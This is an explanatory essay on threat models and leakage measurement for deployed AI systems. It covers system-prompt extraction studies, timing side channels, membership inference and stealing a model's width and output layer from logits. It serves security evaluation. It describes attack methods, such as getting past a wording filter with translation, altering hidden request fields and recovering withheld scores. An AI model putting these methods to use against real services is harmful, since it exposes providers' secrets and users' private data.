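# What an attacker can observe: threat models in the security evaluation of deployed AI systems

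## What a threat model says about an observer

In computer security, a threat model is a set of stated assumptions about what a system protects, from whom, and what that attacker sees, knows and can do. An observer is an attacker described by what they can see. An observation channel is any signal that carries information to the observer, such as text, timing or the contents of a memory chip. Evaluators of AI systems need both terms because claims of secrecy often omit the observer.

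The claim "users cannot read this chatbot's confidential instructions" is too indefinite to test because it doesn't specify what a user can observe. The instructions are the system prompt, text that a developer places before the conversation to set the model's role, its rules and the tools it may call.

Suppose a user can only chat with a model but can keep trying. Zoppi Serpa, Rocha and Pedrini (2026), in *Eight in Ten LLMs Leak System-Prompt Secrets*, catalogued 363 language models. They put a random 16-character code in the system prompt, along with an instruction never to reveal it, and used an AI agent, steered by a human researcher, to try to talk each model into revealing the code. The agent got it from 296 of them, about 82%. Of the other 67, the researchers had discarded 17 and still had 50 in the queue, so none counts as a successful defence. Each success shows only that the model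 revealed a meaningless string at least once, and the researchers claim no more than that.

A user of an agent may instead see only its final output. In *Extracting System Prompt of LLM Services in Complex (Agentic) Settings*, Li, Lin and colleagues (2026) had a model write out its reasoning, tool calls and final answer, and used a script to pass on only the answer. An existing extraction attack then recovered less of the system prompt, but the researchers later built a better one. An employee of the provider who has access to the logs can read the prompt there without an attack.

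A threat model also needs to define what counts as "reading" a system prompt. *Detecting and Mitigating Query-Based System Prompt Leakage Attacks* (2026) counts verbatim copies, near-copies and text equivalent in meaning as leakage. In *Just Ask*, Zheng, Wu and colleagues (2026) report recovering the prompts of 41 commercial models, but they did not have the true prompts, so they scored success by whether separate extractions agreed. Such agreement is decent evidence of a prompt's content but poor evidence of its wording.

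A much stricter reading comes from cryptography. *Observer-Quotient Security* (Alpay and Sarıoğlu, 2026), a theory preprint that does not deal with AI, counts two internal states as the same for a class of observers when every observer in the class receives the same distribution of signals from both. A system prompt is meant to change the replies, so no useful one could pass that test against a chat user. A realistic claim therefore has to be about how much the replies reveal, which requires a measure of leakage.

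### One request and the people who might watch it

*A LINDDUN-based Privacy Threat Modeling Framework for GenAI* (Liao, Bellemans and colleagues, 2026) analyses a human-resources chatbot that answers questions such as how many vacation days an employee has left. In a typical deployment, such a question sets off the following steps.

The application first joins the system prompt, the conversation so far, the employee's question and perhaps a page of the staff handbook into one prompt. The employee sees her own question, while the company that runs the application sees everything. An outside tool provider sees the request the application sends to the tool, which may repeat part of her question. The network carrier cannot read the encrypted packets, but it sees their sizes, times and addresses. Running the model on one's own computer removes the carrier but not every observer. *The Illusion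 of Local Privacy* (2026) considers an ordinary program running under the same user account, and tests whether the local model server isolates its clients from one another.

A tokeniser then cuts the text into tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and replaces each with a number from a fixed list. Anyone with the list can turn the numbers back into text, so an engineer who logs token numbers has logged the text.

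Inside the model, each number selects a vector, which successive layers transform. These vectors are the internal activations. They depend on the prompt, though they look like noise to a person. Liao and colleagues cite work that recovered text from embeddings (the vectors that enter the first layer) and properties of the input from later activations. The cloud operator, who owns the machines, may be able to read the activations from memory, and so may a partner firm that runs some of the layers.

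For every token, the model computes pairs of vectors called keys and values, which it uses when processing later tokens. The server stores them in a key-value cache to avoid recomputing them at each step, and some servers reuse the cache when two requests begin with the same text. This reuse can reveal information to a co-tenant, another customer whose requests run on the same hardware. A co-tenant cannot normally read the cache, but might notice that a request returned sooner than expected.

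The model's final layer computes a score, called a logit, for every token in its vocabulary. If z_i is the score of token i, the probability of that token is p_i = exp(z_i) / Σ_j exp(z_j), and its log-probability is log p_i. The employee sees none of these numbers. A developer who calls the same model through a programming interface may receive the log-probabilities of the few most likely tokens, so two customers of the same model can observe different things.

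The server draws one token from this distribution, adds it to the text and repeats the computation for the next. Many chat services send tokens to the user as they appear. The employee reads the words, while the carrier sees encrypted packets whose sizes and spacing can vary with the tokens. Finally, the service writes a log, which often contains the full prompt and reply. *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* (Hashemi Natanzi and Tang, 2026) includes among its attackers an insider or operator with privileged access to logs, prompts and data stores. Such a person can read the exchange long after it ended.

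Stealing the weights, the numbers that training fixed, does not let an attacker observe this sequence. The stolen file contains nothing about the employee's question, and it usually does not contain the system prompt, because the application supplies that with each request. But the thief can compute every step above for any prompts they choose, as often as they like. Training happens earlier and has its own observers, including people who supply data, share in the computation or keep intermediate copies of the model.

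Some of these positions have been studied more than others. Of the papers Liao and colleagues reviewed, 45% cover a user who reads the system's output, 24% cover someone with access to intermediate computations, and 13% cover a system that gathers information from its own users. A lack of published attacks from a rarely studied position is therefore weak evidence that a system is safe from an attacker in that position.

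### Seeing, knowing and influencing

Li and colleagues write the user's view as y = f(LLM(x | θ)), where θ is the system prompt, x is the user's query, and f is whatever the service does to the model's output before anyone sees it. In a plain chatbot f changes nothing, but in an agent it may drop most of the text. The formula is useful beyond their case because it separates things that threat models tend to merge. The attacker can influence x, and what they see depends on f. The formula does not include what they already know about θ, the model or f before the first query.

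Even careful taxonomies blur the distinction between what an attacker can do and what they can observe. In its report on adversarial machine learning, NIST (2025), the US standards institute, treats an attacker's knowledge separately from their capabilities. But one of those capabilities, "query access", covers both submitting queries and receiving the predictions.

An attacker's prior knowledge can by itself determine whether an attack succeeds. *Mitigating Private Data Leakage in LLMs with Whiteout* (2026) presents a defence that stops a model from disclosing a named person's private details, such as a home address. Its threat model excludes an attacker who knows who the person's neighbour is. Stating that exclusion is good practice, because someone who knows the neighbour can ask for the neighbour's address and learn the street from the same sort of reply anyone else would get. Published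 system prompts can also give an attacker prior knowledge. *Configuration, Not Conscience* (2026) compared officially published prompts with leaked versions of the same prompts and found the published texts much shorter, so an attacker may already know part of the secret text.

Attackers who see the same output can differ in how much of the input they control. *When AI Meets the Web* (2025) studied website chatbots that let visitors alter parts of the request beyond their own message. The study used that flaw to recover system prompts from 219 live chatbots, a success rate of 73%, by reading ordinary replies. An evaluator who gave the attacker the same replies, but only the message box to type in, would have missed the flaw.

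A passive attacker only records, while an active one sends queries, plants documents or alters traffic. The network carrier is usually passive. Liao and colleagues make a related distinction between service providers. An honest-but-curious provider runs the service as promised but studies what passes through it, while a malicious one might steer the conversation to draw out more information than the task requires.

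Active attackers also differ in whether they work from a fixed list of queries or are adaptive, choosing each query after reading the last reply. Adapting is a real advantage against a chatbot, because a refusal gives the attacker information about which wording the model or a filter caught. Hashemi Natanzi and Tang list the adaptive querier, whom they associate with model extraction and privacy probing, separately from the ordinary user.

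A threat model also covers how many observations an attacker can make. If each query independently extracts a secret with probability p, n queries succeed at least once with probability 1 − (1 − p)^n. At p = 1%, one query nearly always fails, but a hundred queries succeed at least once about 63% of the time. Real queries are not independent, and adaptive ones should do better. Still, a report that an attack succeeded once, or that none did, means little without the number of tries. Zheng and colleagues allowed 20 attempts per model; a service that lets a customer make 20,000 gives an attacker a thousand times as many. Similarly, Alpay and Sarıoğlu make the time horizon part of the security statement because a proof about one step may not limit what leaks later.

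### Black-box, grey-box and white-box

Papers often summarise all of this by calling the attacker white-box, black-box or grey-box. *On Understanding, Identifying, and Mitigating Vulnerabilities in Agentic Large Language Models* (Hossain, Hossain and Ansari, 2026), a survey of security research on AI agents, defines these terms in a fairly standard way. Its white-box attacker has the weights, the architecture, the training information and the operational parameters. Its black-box attacker has only inputs and outputs, typically through an API or a user interface. Its grey-box attacker has partial information, such as architectural designs, training regimes, or access to logs and documentation, but not all the model's parameters.

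Two people can both fit the grey-box definition but have access to different information. A supplier's engineer has the architecture documents and a description of the training, but she has never seen a customer's conversation and can only try to extract the chatbot's instructions through the chat window, like any other user. A support contractor can read the logs but doesn't know how many layers the model has. If the logs contain full prompts, he can look up the instructions there. A company that had tested only against the engineer could truthfully report resistance to a grey-box attacker, even if the contractor could read the instructions.

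Other definitions add to the range of meanings. NIST's examples include an attacker who knows the architecture but not the parameters, and one who knows the parameters but not the training data; the second could run the model themselves. *Spore* (Cui, Yue and colleagues, 2026) uses the label for a black-box attacker who also receives log-probabilities. *On the Privacy of LLMs* (2026) uses it for the access an attacker needs to plant a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that a trigger later sets off. If the definitions are arranged in a table by what the attacker can see, know and influence, most cells are empty.

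| "Grey-box" attacker | Sees | Knows beforehand | Can influence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Holder of design documents (Hossain and colleagues) | Not stated | Architecture, training regime | Not stated |
| Reader of logs (Hossain and colleagues) | Logs | Not stated | Not stated |
| API customer (Cui and colleagues) | Replies, likeliest tokens and their log-probabilities | Not stated | Own prompts |
| Planter of a backdoor (*On the Privacy of LLMs*) | Not stated | Not stated | Training, enough to plant the backdoor |

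The other two labels are firmer, though not firm. Zheng and colleagues give their black-box attacker the text that a chat interface returns, whereas Li and colleagues give theirs only what survives post-processing. NIST's white-box attacker has full knowledge of the system, training data included, and so would have nothing left to learn from an attack on the privacy of that data. (Privacy auditors use the labels differently again.)

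The labels "white-box" and "black-box" also do not rank attackers by strength. One attacker is stronger than another if it sees, knows and can influence everything the other does, and more. Any attack open to the weaker attacker is then open to the stronger, so evidence that an attack succeeds also applies to stronger attackers, while evidence that a defence succeeds applies only to weaker ones. Neither the contractor who reads the logs nor the thief who steals the weights is stronger in this sense. The thief has the "whiter" box but may never see the system prompt, so an evaluator has to test the two separately.

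### Kerckhoffs's principle and its limit

How much to assume an attacker knows is an old question in cryptography. Kerckhoffs's principle, which Auguste Kerckhoffs set out for military ciphers in 1883, holds that a system should remain secure even when the enemy knows its whole design and lacks only the key. For the chatbot, the design includes the model behind it, the existence of a system prompt and any filters on the replies. A filter that blocks replies containing a sentence from the prompt may stop an attacker who is unaware of it, but an attacker who knows that it compares wording can ask for a translation. Using another language is not unusual. Of the 300 captures that Zoppi Serpa and colleagues logged, including four on models added later, 170 involved a language other than English.

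*Mitigating Private Data Leakage in LLMs with Whiteout* comes close to applying Kerckhoffs's principle by testing its defence both against attackers who know the protection scheme and against attackers who do not. It calls the informed attackers "adaptive", a different sense of the word from choosing queries based on earlier replies. Some of these attackers also have the weights or part of the private information, which is more than the principle requires. Evaluators who grant several advantages at once should also vary them separately, so that they can tell which one mattered when a defence fails.

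The principle concerns knowledge of the design. It doesn't imply that a system will stay secure against an attacker who sees the secret itself, just as no cipher protects a letter from someone reading over the writer's shoulder. The contractor's access to the logs therefore doesn't show that the chatbot's design is flawed. Either access controls have to keep him out, or the claim of confidentiality has to include an exception for him.

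It is also harder to tell the design from the key in an AI system than in a cipher. A cipher key is short, random and easy to replace. Model weights are part of the public design if a company releases them, but they are the main secret if it sells access to the model, and they can't be replaced quickly after a theft. OWASP's *LLM07:2025 System Prompt Leakage*, guidance from a non-profit software-security project, in effect treats the system prompt as part of the design. It advises developers not to rely on the prompt as a secret or a security control, and to keep credentials out of it.

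### Names for what the attacker wants

Much of the literature on these secrets is about three attacks. Membership inference means deciding whether a given record was in a model's training data. Inversion means reconstructing an input, such as a prompt, from something computed from it. Model extraction means recovering a model's parameters, dimensions or behaviour from what it reveals.

These names describe an attacker's goal but don't specify the attacker's position. *An Invariant Latent Space Perspective on Language Model Inversion* (2025) describes inversion by an adversary who sees only outputs and partly recovers a hidden system prompt, while the attacks on embeddings that Liao and colleagues cite require access to the internal computation. The defences differ accordingly. Hashemi Natanzi and Tang point out that limiting what a model memorises in its weights will not prevent an over-permissive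 retrieval system from exposing a document, and that access rules on retrieval will not protect a secret that a developer put in the system prompt.

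## How an observer's view becomes a leakage figure

Researchers in quantitative information flow, a branch of computer security, measure leakage as how much better an observer can guess a secret after an observation than before it. They have mostly applied the method to password checkers, cryptographic programs and anonymity protocols. It also works for a chatbot, because it requires only a secret, an observer and a description of what the observer sees.

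### The best guess, before and after

Suppose the system prompt of the human-resources chatbot names an office that the company is about to close, and tells the model to keep this to itself. An employee knows that the office is in Lyon, Turin, Austin or Denver and thinks the four equally likely. Her beliefs form the prior distribution π, where π(x) is the probability she gives to secret x before she observes anything. If she has one guess, she should name the likeliest office. Her chance of being right is the secret's prior vulnerability:

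V(π) = max_x π(x)

With four equally likely offices it is 25%.

She then asks the chatbot about transfers. Say the wording of the reply always gives away the continent of the closing office, and nothing else about it. A channel describes this sort of link between a secret and an observation: C(y|x) is the probability that the observer sees y when the secret is x. Alvim, Chatzikokolakis and colleagues (2019), in *An axiomatization of information flow measures*, assume that the observer knows the whole channel, much as Kerckhoffs's principle would have it. For each possible reply she can therefore work out which office is now likeliest. Her chance of being right, averaged over the replies she might get, is the posterior vulnerability:

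V(π, C) = Σ_y max_x π(x) C(y|x)

Leakage, in bits, compares the two:

leakage = log2 [ V(π, C) / V(π) ]

The reply leaves the observer with two candidates, so she guesses correctly 50% of the time. Her chance has doubled from 25%, which makes the leakage 1 bit. Researchers call this quantity min-entropy leakage.

Now give her a stopwatch. Suppose replies are slow 80% of the time if the office is Lyon or Austin, but only 20% of the time if it is Turin or Denver. The channel then has four possible observations:

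| Secret | European wording, slow | European wording, fast | American wording, slow | American wording, fast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lyon | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0 | 0 |
| Turin | 0.2 | 0.8 | 0 | 0 |
| Austin | 0 | 0 | 0.8 | 0.2 |
| Denver | 0 | 0 | 0.2 | 0.8 |

The largest entry in each column is 0.8. Multiplying each by the prior of 1/4 and adding the four results gives a posterior vulnerability of 0.8.

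| What the employee sees | Best guess is right | Leakage |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 25% | 0 bits |
| Text | 50% | 1 bit |
| Text and timing | 80% | 1.68 bits |
| The system prompt itself | 100% | 2 bits |

These figures depend on what she knew beforehand. If rumours had already made her 70% sure of Lyon, with 10% for each of the others, the text alone would raise her chance of being right from 70% to 80%. The same reply would then leak only 0.19 bits, although she would end up much better informed than the colleague who had heard no rumours. A leakage figure should therefore come with the observer's resulting chance of being right.

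They also depend on how many replies she can time. If the delays vary independently from one reply to the next, timing 13 replies and going with the majority would let her pick the right office within the pair about 99% of the time. The leakage would then be nearly the full 2 bits.

In this example, timing alone leaks 0.68 bits, text alone leaks 1 bit, and together they leak 1.68 bits. Leakages don't always add up this way. For example, a service might flip a coin for each request and, on heads, reply slowly and reverse a yes-or-no secret before putting it in the text. An observer who sees both the delay and the text can determine the secret exactly, but neither signal alone reveals anything about it, so an evaluator who tested them separately would find no leakage.

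### Why the choice of measure matters

Earlier work measured leakage with Shannon entropy, which is roughly the average number of yes-or-no questions someone needs to pin down a secret. The drop in entropy from an observation is the mutual information between the secret and the observation. Kaneko and Baldwin use this measure in the study discussed below, but it can rank leaks in the wrong order.

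The standard counterexample comes from the computer scientist Geoffrey Smith, and *Source-level reasoning* (2024) repeats it. It compares two programs that each hold a random 64-bit secret number. In a deployed AI system, the secret could be a credential that a developer has unwisely put in a system prompt. The all-or-nothing program outputs the whole number if it is divisible by 8, and otherwise outputs 1. The partial program always outputs the last nine bits.

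| Program | Mutual information | Chance of guessing the secret in one try | Min-entropy leakage |
|---|---|---|---|
| All-or-nothing | 8.2 bits | About 1 in 8 | 61 bits |
| Partial | 9 bits | About 1 in 36 quadrillion | 9 bits |

The partial program leaks slightly more when leakage is measured by mutual information. Yet its credential is still safe from guessing, while an attacker facing the all-or-nothing program gains access one time in eight. Chatbots can behave somewhat like the all-or-nothing program, since they may refuse nine requests for the system prompt and then print all of it.

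Min-entropy leakage has its own blind spot, because it assumes that the attacker has one guess and needs the whole secret. *Quantitative Information Flow Under Generic Leakage Functions and Adaptive Adversaries* describes the dispute between the two measures as a long-standing one. Alvim and colleagues avoid having to choose a single winner. They describe the attacker's aim with a gain function g(w, x), the benefit of taking action w when the secret is x, and define vulnerability as the expected gain from the best action:

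V_g(π) = max_w Σ_x π(x) g(w, x)

If there are infinitely many actions, the maximum becomes a supremum. When the attacker has one try to guess the secret, the gain is 1 for a right guess and 0 for a wrong one. Other gain functions describe an attacker who has three tries, wants only part of the secret, or is penalized for mistakes.

The chatbot example changes a good deal under different aims. An employee who only wants to know which continent is affected goes from 50% to 100% on the text alone, and the stopwatch adds nothing. A journalist who gains 1 by naming the right office, loses 1 by naming the wrong one and can stay silent for 0 is in the opposite position. After reading the text she has even odds, so publishing has an expected gain of zero and the text was no use to her. With the timing, publishing is worth 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6. (Her prior vulnerability is zero, so the ratio in the leakage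 formula is undefined. Alvim and colleagues also define an additive version of leakage, which takes the difference instead.)

Whether timing or a system prompt "leaks" depends on what the attacker wants. For system prompts, counting only verbatim copies as leakage uses a different gain function from counting paraphrases too, so one set of replies can yield two quite different figures, both correct.

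Averaging is also a choice. If a chatbot prints its credential in one conversation out of 10,000 and reveals nothing in the rest, the average vulnerability is about 0.01%. Alvim and colleagues also analyse a more cautious definition that uses the worst observation, however rare, which gives 100% for this chatbot. The cautious figure seems the better guide when thousands of customers use the same service and a single disclosure permanently compromises the credential.

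### Richer views and weaker attacks

An observer who sees more should never be worse off. The data-processing inequality makes this precise. Recall the agent whose raw output includes reasoning and tool calls, and the script that passes on only the final answer. Someone who sees the raw output can run the same script herself, and so can make any guess that a reader of the final answer can make. If C is the channel to the raw output and R is the script, then

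V(π, C) ≥ V(π, CR)

where CR means applying C and then R. The inequality holds for every prior and every gain function. Alvim and colleagues show that it is closely tied to another reasonable demand. If posterior vulnerability is an average over observations, a measure satisfies the inequality exactly when it never gives negative leakage.

The converse also holds. If one channel leaks at least as much as another under every gain function, with all secrets equally likely, then some processing step turns the first channel's output into the second's (Fernandes, McIver and Sadeghi, 2025, *Composition Theorems for f-Differential Privacy*). (The paper uses this theory to analyse differential privacy, which limits how much one record can change what an observer sees.) The converse explains why many pairs of observers can't be ranked, since if neither could reconstruct the other's view from her own,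 each does better than the other for some aim.

The inequality holds on average over all possible runs, but a single run can violate it. Soares, Alvim and Fernandes (2025), in *A new measure for dynamic leakage based on quantitative information flow*, give the example of a program that reports whether a health database contains a case of some disease. To protect patients, the program reports the true answer with probability 2/3 and the opposite otherwise. A later step changes half of the "yes" reports to "no". Suppose the truth is "no", the program reports "yes", and the later step changes that back to "no". An insider who saw the program's report would guess "yes" and be wrong, while an outsider who saw only the final report would guess "no" and be right. Over many runs with both answers equally likely, though, the insider is right 67% of the time and the outsider 58%.

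A monitor that stops a conversation once too much has leaked needs to measure leakage in a single run. Soares and colleagues discuss an attacker who is 87.5% sure that a two-bit secret is 00, until an output rules out 00 and leaves 10 and 11 equally likely. Her confidence in her best guess falls to 50%, so a monitor that compared confidence before and after would record negative leakage, even though she has learned the first bit. The researchers propose judging both the old guess and the new one by the updated probabilities. The old guess is then certainly wrong and the new one is right half the time, so the output helped her.

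Measured attacks can violate the inequality much more often, because real attackers are not ideal observers. A classifier trained on text and timing may do worse than one trained on text alone if there are few training examples and the timing is noisy. That result is evidence of a weak attack, not of a safer system, because the attacker could have ignored the timing. An evaluator who tests several views should therefore use the best result from any of them as the result for the observer with the richest view.

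Attacks therefore give lower bounds on leakage. If an attack correctly identifies the closing office in 60% of a large number of trials, the posterior vulnerability is at least 60%, allowing for sampling error, and the leakage is at least 1.26 bits. A failed attack gives no upper bound on leakage, because a better attacker might succeed.

An upper bound on leakage needs a proof, and the simplest proof counts the possible observations. Each term in the sum for posterior vulnerability, max_x π(x) C(y|x), is at most V(π), because C(y|x) is a probability. With m possible observations, the sum is at most m × V(π), so the leakage is at most log2 m bits. A service that can only answer "approved" or "declined" leaks at most 1 bit per reply and 10 bits in ten replies, even to an adaptive attacker.

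The same argument is nearly useless for free text. A model that chooses each of 100 tokens from a vocabulary of 100,000 has so many possible replies that the upper bound on leakage is about 1,660 bits, enough for a fairly long secret. Proving a tighter bound requires a detailed description of the channel, which nobody has for a large language model. I expect this to remain the main reason that evidence about chatbots comes from attacks and mostly gives lower bounds on leakage.

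### What one extra signal does to a proof

A proof also covers only the observations it counts. For the employee who reads the text, the counting argument correctly gives a ceiling of 1 bit. Once she has a stopwatch, the true leakage is 1.68 bits.

Alpay and Sarıoğlu, in their general cryptographic preprint, build this dependence on the observer into the definition of security. They measure how far apart two internal states look by the total variation distance between the observations P and Q that the states produce:

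TV(P, Q) = ½ Σ_y |P(y) − Q(y)|

The distance between two states is the largest value that any admitted observer can achieve. States at distance zero count as equivalent, and grouping them gives the "observer quotient" of the title.

When the observer sees only text, Lyon and Turin fall into one group and Austin and Denver into another. If the observer can also see timing under the definition, the distance between Lyon and Turin rises from 0 to 0.6 and each office is in its own group. When two states are equally likely and at distance d, the best guess between them is right with probability (1 + d)/2. For Lyon and Turin with timing, this gives the 80% from before.

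Alpay and Sarıoğlu remark that a proof for a small class of observers may no longer hold once a single side channel is added. This follows directly from the definition and doesn't depend on the harder theorems in the preprint. It matters because a developer can add such a channel without changing the part of the system that the proof describes, for instance by streaming replies that the service used to send whole.

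Their framework also covers internal changes that no admitted observer can see when they happen. In their example, a program alters a cache in a way that depends on a secret, while its output stays the same. An evaluator who compares outputs at that moment will find no difference, but a later measurement of speed may reveal the change.

A small tolerance also allows differences to add up. If an evaluator accepts two states as close enough when their distance is at most 0.05, eleven states can form a chain in which every neighbouring pair passes but the first and last are 0.5 apart. An evaluator who compares each version of a system prompt only with the one before it would miss the larger difference.

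### How many queries does an attacker need?

Kaneko and Baldwin (2025), in *Bits Leaked per Query*, tried to connect leakage with the number of queries an attack takes. They tested GPT-4o mini, DeepSeek-R1, three sizes of OLMo 2 and two versions of Llama 4. These models date from 2024 and early 2025 and are now old, so the comparison between observers is more interesting than the exact counts, which are a poor guide to current services.

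The researchers gave the attacker four views of each model: the answer text alone, the text with logits, the text with the model's written reasoning, and the text with both. In the system-prompt test, an attack succeeded if the recovered text scored at least 0.80 on ROUGE-L, which measures how much wording two texts share in the same order. Each attack could use up to 2,000 queries. In two other tests, the attacker tried to elicit harmful content and to recover text that a model had been made to forget.

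Across this work, an attacker reportedly needed about a thousand queries when only the answer text was visible, about a hundred when logits were visible too, and a few dozen when the reasoning was shown. What a provider might regard as a transparency setting can therefore greatly reduce the number of queries an attacker needs.

The advantage depended on attackers using the extra signals. Kaneko and Baldwin also tried attacks that paraphrased a fixed set of requests and ignored the logits, and these produced identical results with and without logits. If they had run only those attacks, they might have concluded that exposing logits was harmless.

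They then estimated the mutual information between what the attacker saw and whether the attack succeeded. For adaptive attacks, the number of queries was almost exactly inversely proportional to this figure. The slope on a plot with logarithmic axes should be −1, and the averages for the seven models ranged from −0.97 to −1.03. For the paraphrasing attacks, the slopes ranged from −0.32 to 0.26.

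I have several reservations about how much this shows:

- The estimate concerns a yes-or-no label, success or failure, so it can never exceed 1 bit. It is not the number of bits of the system prompt that a reply gives away.
- The description of the set-up lists only the five open-weight models for system-prompt leakage, while the results refer to all seven.
- One of the two adaptive methods, greedy coordinate gradient, normally uses gradients computed from a model's weights. An attacker who can do that sees more than any of the four views includes.
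- When the researchers made the models' output less random, the points on the plot moved upwards in parallel. Attacks then took more queries at the same estimated leakage, so leakage can't have been the only thing that determined the cost.

### Checking the bound

The theorem behind the study makes a stronger claim than the experiments. It states that any attacker who wants an error rate of at most ε must make at least

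N ≥ log2(1/ε) / I_max

queries, where I_max is the most information, in bits, that one query can yield about the secret. (Here ε is an error rate, and has nothing to do with the ε of differential privacy.)

The lower bound for binary secrets is false as stated. Suppose the secret is the result of a fair coin toss and one reply reveals it. The leakage is 1 bit, and an attacker needs only one query to be right every time. For an error rate of 1%, however, the formula gives a minimum of log2(100) / 1, or about 6.6 queries.

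The problem is in one step of the proof. Fano's inequality, a standard result that relates errors to information, gives N × I_max ≥ 1 − h(ε) for a fair binary secret, where h(ε) = −ε log2 ε − (1 − ε) log2(1 − ε). The proof then replaces 1 − h(ε) with the larger quantity log2(1/ε), and nothing in the argument justifies this. Without that replacement, the bound is (1 − h(ε)) / I_max. In the coin example, this is 0.92 queries, which is consistent with one query being enough.

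With noisy signals, an attacker does need more observations to be more certain, roughly as the formula predicts, but the formula still gives the wrong number. From one stopwatch reading, the employee can pick the right office within a pair 80% of the time, which amounts to 0.28 bits per reading. The formula gives 24 readings for a 1% error rate, but a majority vote over 13 readings already has an error rate below 1%.

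Kaneko and Baldwin also give a version for secrets with many possible values, and this one does hold under the right conditions. If there are K equally likely secrets, then

N ≥ ((1 − ε) log2 K − 1) / I_max

A 20-bit secret has about a million possible values. If the attacker accepts a 10% error rate, the numerator is 0.9 × 20 − 1 = 17. The attacker then needs at least 170 queries at 0.1 bits per query, or at least 29 at 0.6 bits per query. The simpler formula also holds for a secret of this size, but it gives a weaker bound of only 34 queries at 0.1 bits per query.

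For an adaptive attacker, I_max has to cap what any query can reveal given all the earlier replies. Measuring only the most informative first query isn't enough, because early replies can help the attacker choose a later query that reveals more than any first query could.

Even the correct version gives a provider a weaker guarantee than it seems to. Suppose the provider allows each customer 100 queries at 0.1 bits each, or 10 bits in total. Rearranging the inequality shows that the attacker's success rate is at most (10 + 1)/20, or 55%. A service can come close to this bound by revealing the whole 20-bit secret to half of its attackers and nothing to the rest, which also leaks exactly 10 bits of mutual information on average. If the provider could instead prove a limit of 10 bits of min-entropy leakage, the attacker's chance of guessing the secret in one try would be at most about 0.1%.

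Both ways of setting a query limit require an upper bound on what each query leaks. Kaneko and Baldwin estimate mutual information with three methods, all of which give lower bounds, and report the largest estimate. This is a sensible way to show that a channel leaks, but a provider who divided by that estimate could set the limit too high.

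## Observers who see only what the service returns

Two customers who both see "inputs and outputs alone" may receive very different outputs. A classifier that sorts photographs of skin lesions into ten categories can return the single word "benign", the three most likely categories with their probabilities, or all ten probabilities. Similarly, a language-model service can return text alone, text with the log-probabilities of the few most likely tokens at each step, or a score for every token in the vocabulary. Some services also show reasoning that the model writes before its answer.

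The first three views are nested, since anyone with all the scores can work out the label. Visible reasoning is separate and adds text but no scores, so someone who sees the reasoning and someone who sees the scores can each learn things the other can't. Services also differ in the controls they offer on the input side, and one of these controls can let an observer who sees very little recover the full set of scores.

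### Labels and scores

Suppose a clinic trained the classifier on its patients' photographs. Someone with a patient's photograph may want to know whether it was in the training set, because that would show that the patient attended the clinic. Confidence scores help with this attack, called membership inference, because training makes a model more confident on the examples it learns from. The classifier might give the correct category 99% for a photograph from the training set and 85% for a similar new one. The simplest attack guesses "member" whenever the score exceeds a threshold. Shokri and colleagues, whose 2017 paper established membership inference, instead trained "shadow" models on their own data, so that they knew which records each model was trained on. They then trained a second classifier to distinguish the score vectors of members from those of non-members.

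One defence is to make the scores less informative. MemGuard, which Jia and colleagues published in 2019, adds noise to each score vector before the service returns it. The noise is designed so that an attacker's classifier is likely to misclassify the vector, but it never changes which category has the highest score, so customers get the same labels as before.

The unchanged label is also the weakness. An observer who receives masked scores can ignore everything except the top category, so by the data-processing inequality masking can't push leakage below what the labels leak on their own. Even a crude attack on labels leaks something. Guess "member" whenever the label is correct, and suppose that half of the candidate records are members. The attack is then right with probability

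½ + (training accuracy − test accuracy) / 2

With 100% accuracy on the training photographs and 70% on new ones, that comes to 65%.

Choquette-Choo and colleagues (2021) improved on this by measuring how stable a label is. In one version of their attack, the attacker submits altered copies of a record, such as shifted or rotated images, and counts how many still get the correct label. In another, the attacker uses the returned labels to search for the smallest change that flips the classification. Flipping the label usually takes a larger change for examples the model was trained on, so a stable label suggests that the record was in the training data. The attacker can use this stability in place of the score that the service withheld, but measuring it takes extra queries.

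These attacks did about as well as attacks that use the scores, and MemGuard, which alters only the reply, did not stop them. Among the defences that Choquette-Choo and colleagues tried, only differentially private training and a strong penalty on large weights, which both alter the trained model, worked against every attack.

Later work changed how researchers judge such results. In *Membership Inference Attacks From First Principles* (2022), Nicholas Carlini and co-authors argued that average accuracy hides whether an attack can identify some members with certainty. An attack that does so for 10% of members, and answers "not a member" for everyone else, has an accuracy of only 55%. An attack that is slightly better than a coin toss on every record can have the same accuracy, but the first attack is much worse for the patients it identifies. Carlini and his co-authors recommended reporting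 how many members an attack finds while wrongly labeling very few non-members as members.

The early results also carry over poorly to large language models. Duan and colleagues (2024) tested several attacks on models trained on a large public text collection and found that most barely beat guessing. One likely reason is that such a model sees most of its training text only about once, and so has less chance to become unusually confident about it. This is evidence about particular attacks on typical records. It doesn't rule out leakage of a passage that appears in the training data hundreds of times. (An observer with the weights can compute the scores directly, so masking them is irrelevant there.)

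### Why scores reveal the width of a model

A language model's scores also carry information about the model itself. The last step of the computation multiplies an internal activation vector h, with d entries, by a matrix W to get one logit for each of the v tokens in the vocabulary. The model's width, d, is usually far smaller than v.

A toy model with a vocabulary of five and a width of two shows the consequence. Let h = (a, b), and let W produce the logits

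(a, b, a + b, a − b, 2a + b)

Three prompts might give the following results:

| Prompt | h, which the observer cannot see | Logits of the five tokens |
|---|---|---|
| First | (1, 2) | 1, 2, 3, −1, 4 |
| Second | (3, 1) | 3, 1, 4, 2, 7 |
| Third | (2, −1) | 2, −1, 1, 3, 3 |

The third row of logits is the second minus the first. Any further row would also be a linear combination of the first two, because every row depends on only two numbers. The logit vectors therefore all lie on a plane in five-dimensional space. An observer who knows nothing about W can collect vectors until new ones are all linear combinations of earlier ones. The number of linearly independent vectors collected is the width.

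Two groups turned this observation into attacks at about the same time. In *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model*, Carlini, Paleka and colleagues (2024) sent a model more random prompts than its width and stacked the resulting logit vectors into a matrix. Rounding errors mean that real vectors are never exact combinations of each other, so the researchers used singular value decomposition, which measures how much the data vary in each independent direction. The values drop sharply after the first d directions, where d is the model's width. The researchers tested the method on six open models with widths between 768 and 8,192, and for five of them the estimate was off by at most about one. For the sixth, GPT-2 Small, the estimate was 757 instead of 768 because the model uses only 757 of its dimensions.

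The same decomposition gives the matrix W, up to an unknown transformation. For any invertible d × d matrix G, WG and G⁻¹h produce the same logits as W and h, so the attacker cannot distinguish the two pairs, however many logit vectors they collect. The attacker learns which directions the layer can produce but not the coordinates the model uses internally.

### Recovering scores that the service withholds

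Carlini and colleagues knew of no commercial service that returned full logit vectors. Several services returned the log-probabilities of the five most likely tokens and offered a setting called logit bias, which lets customers add a number of their choice to a token's logit. Developers use it to block unwanted words or keep replies within a fixed format.

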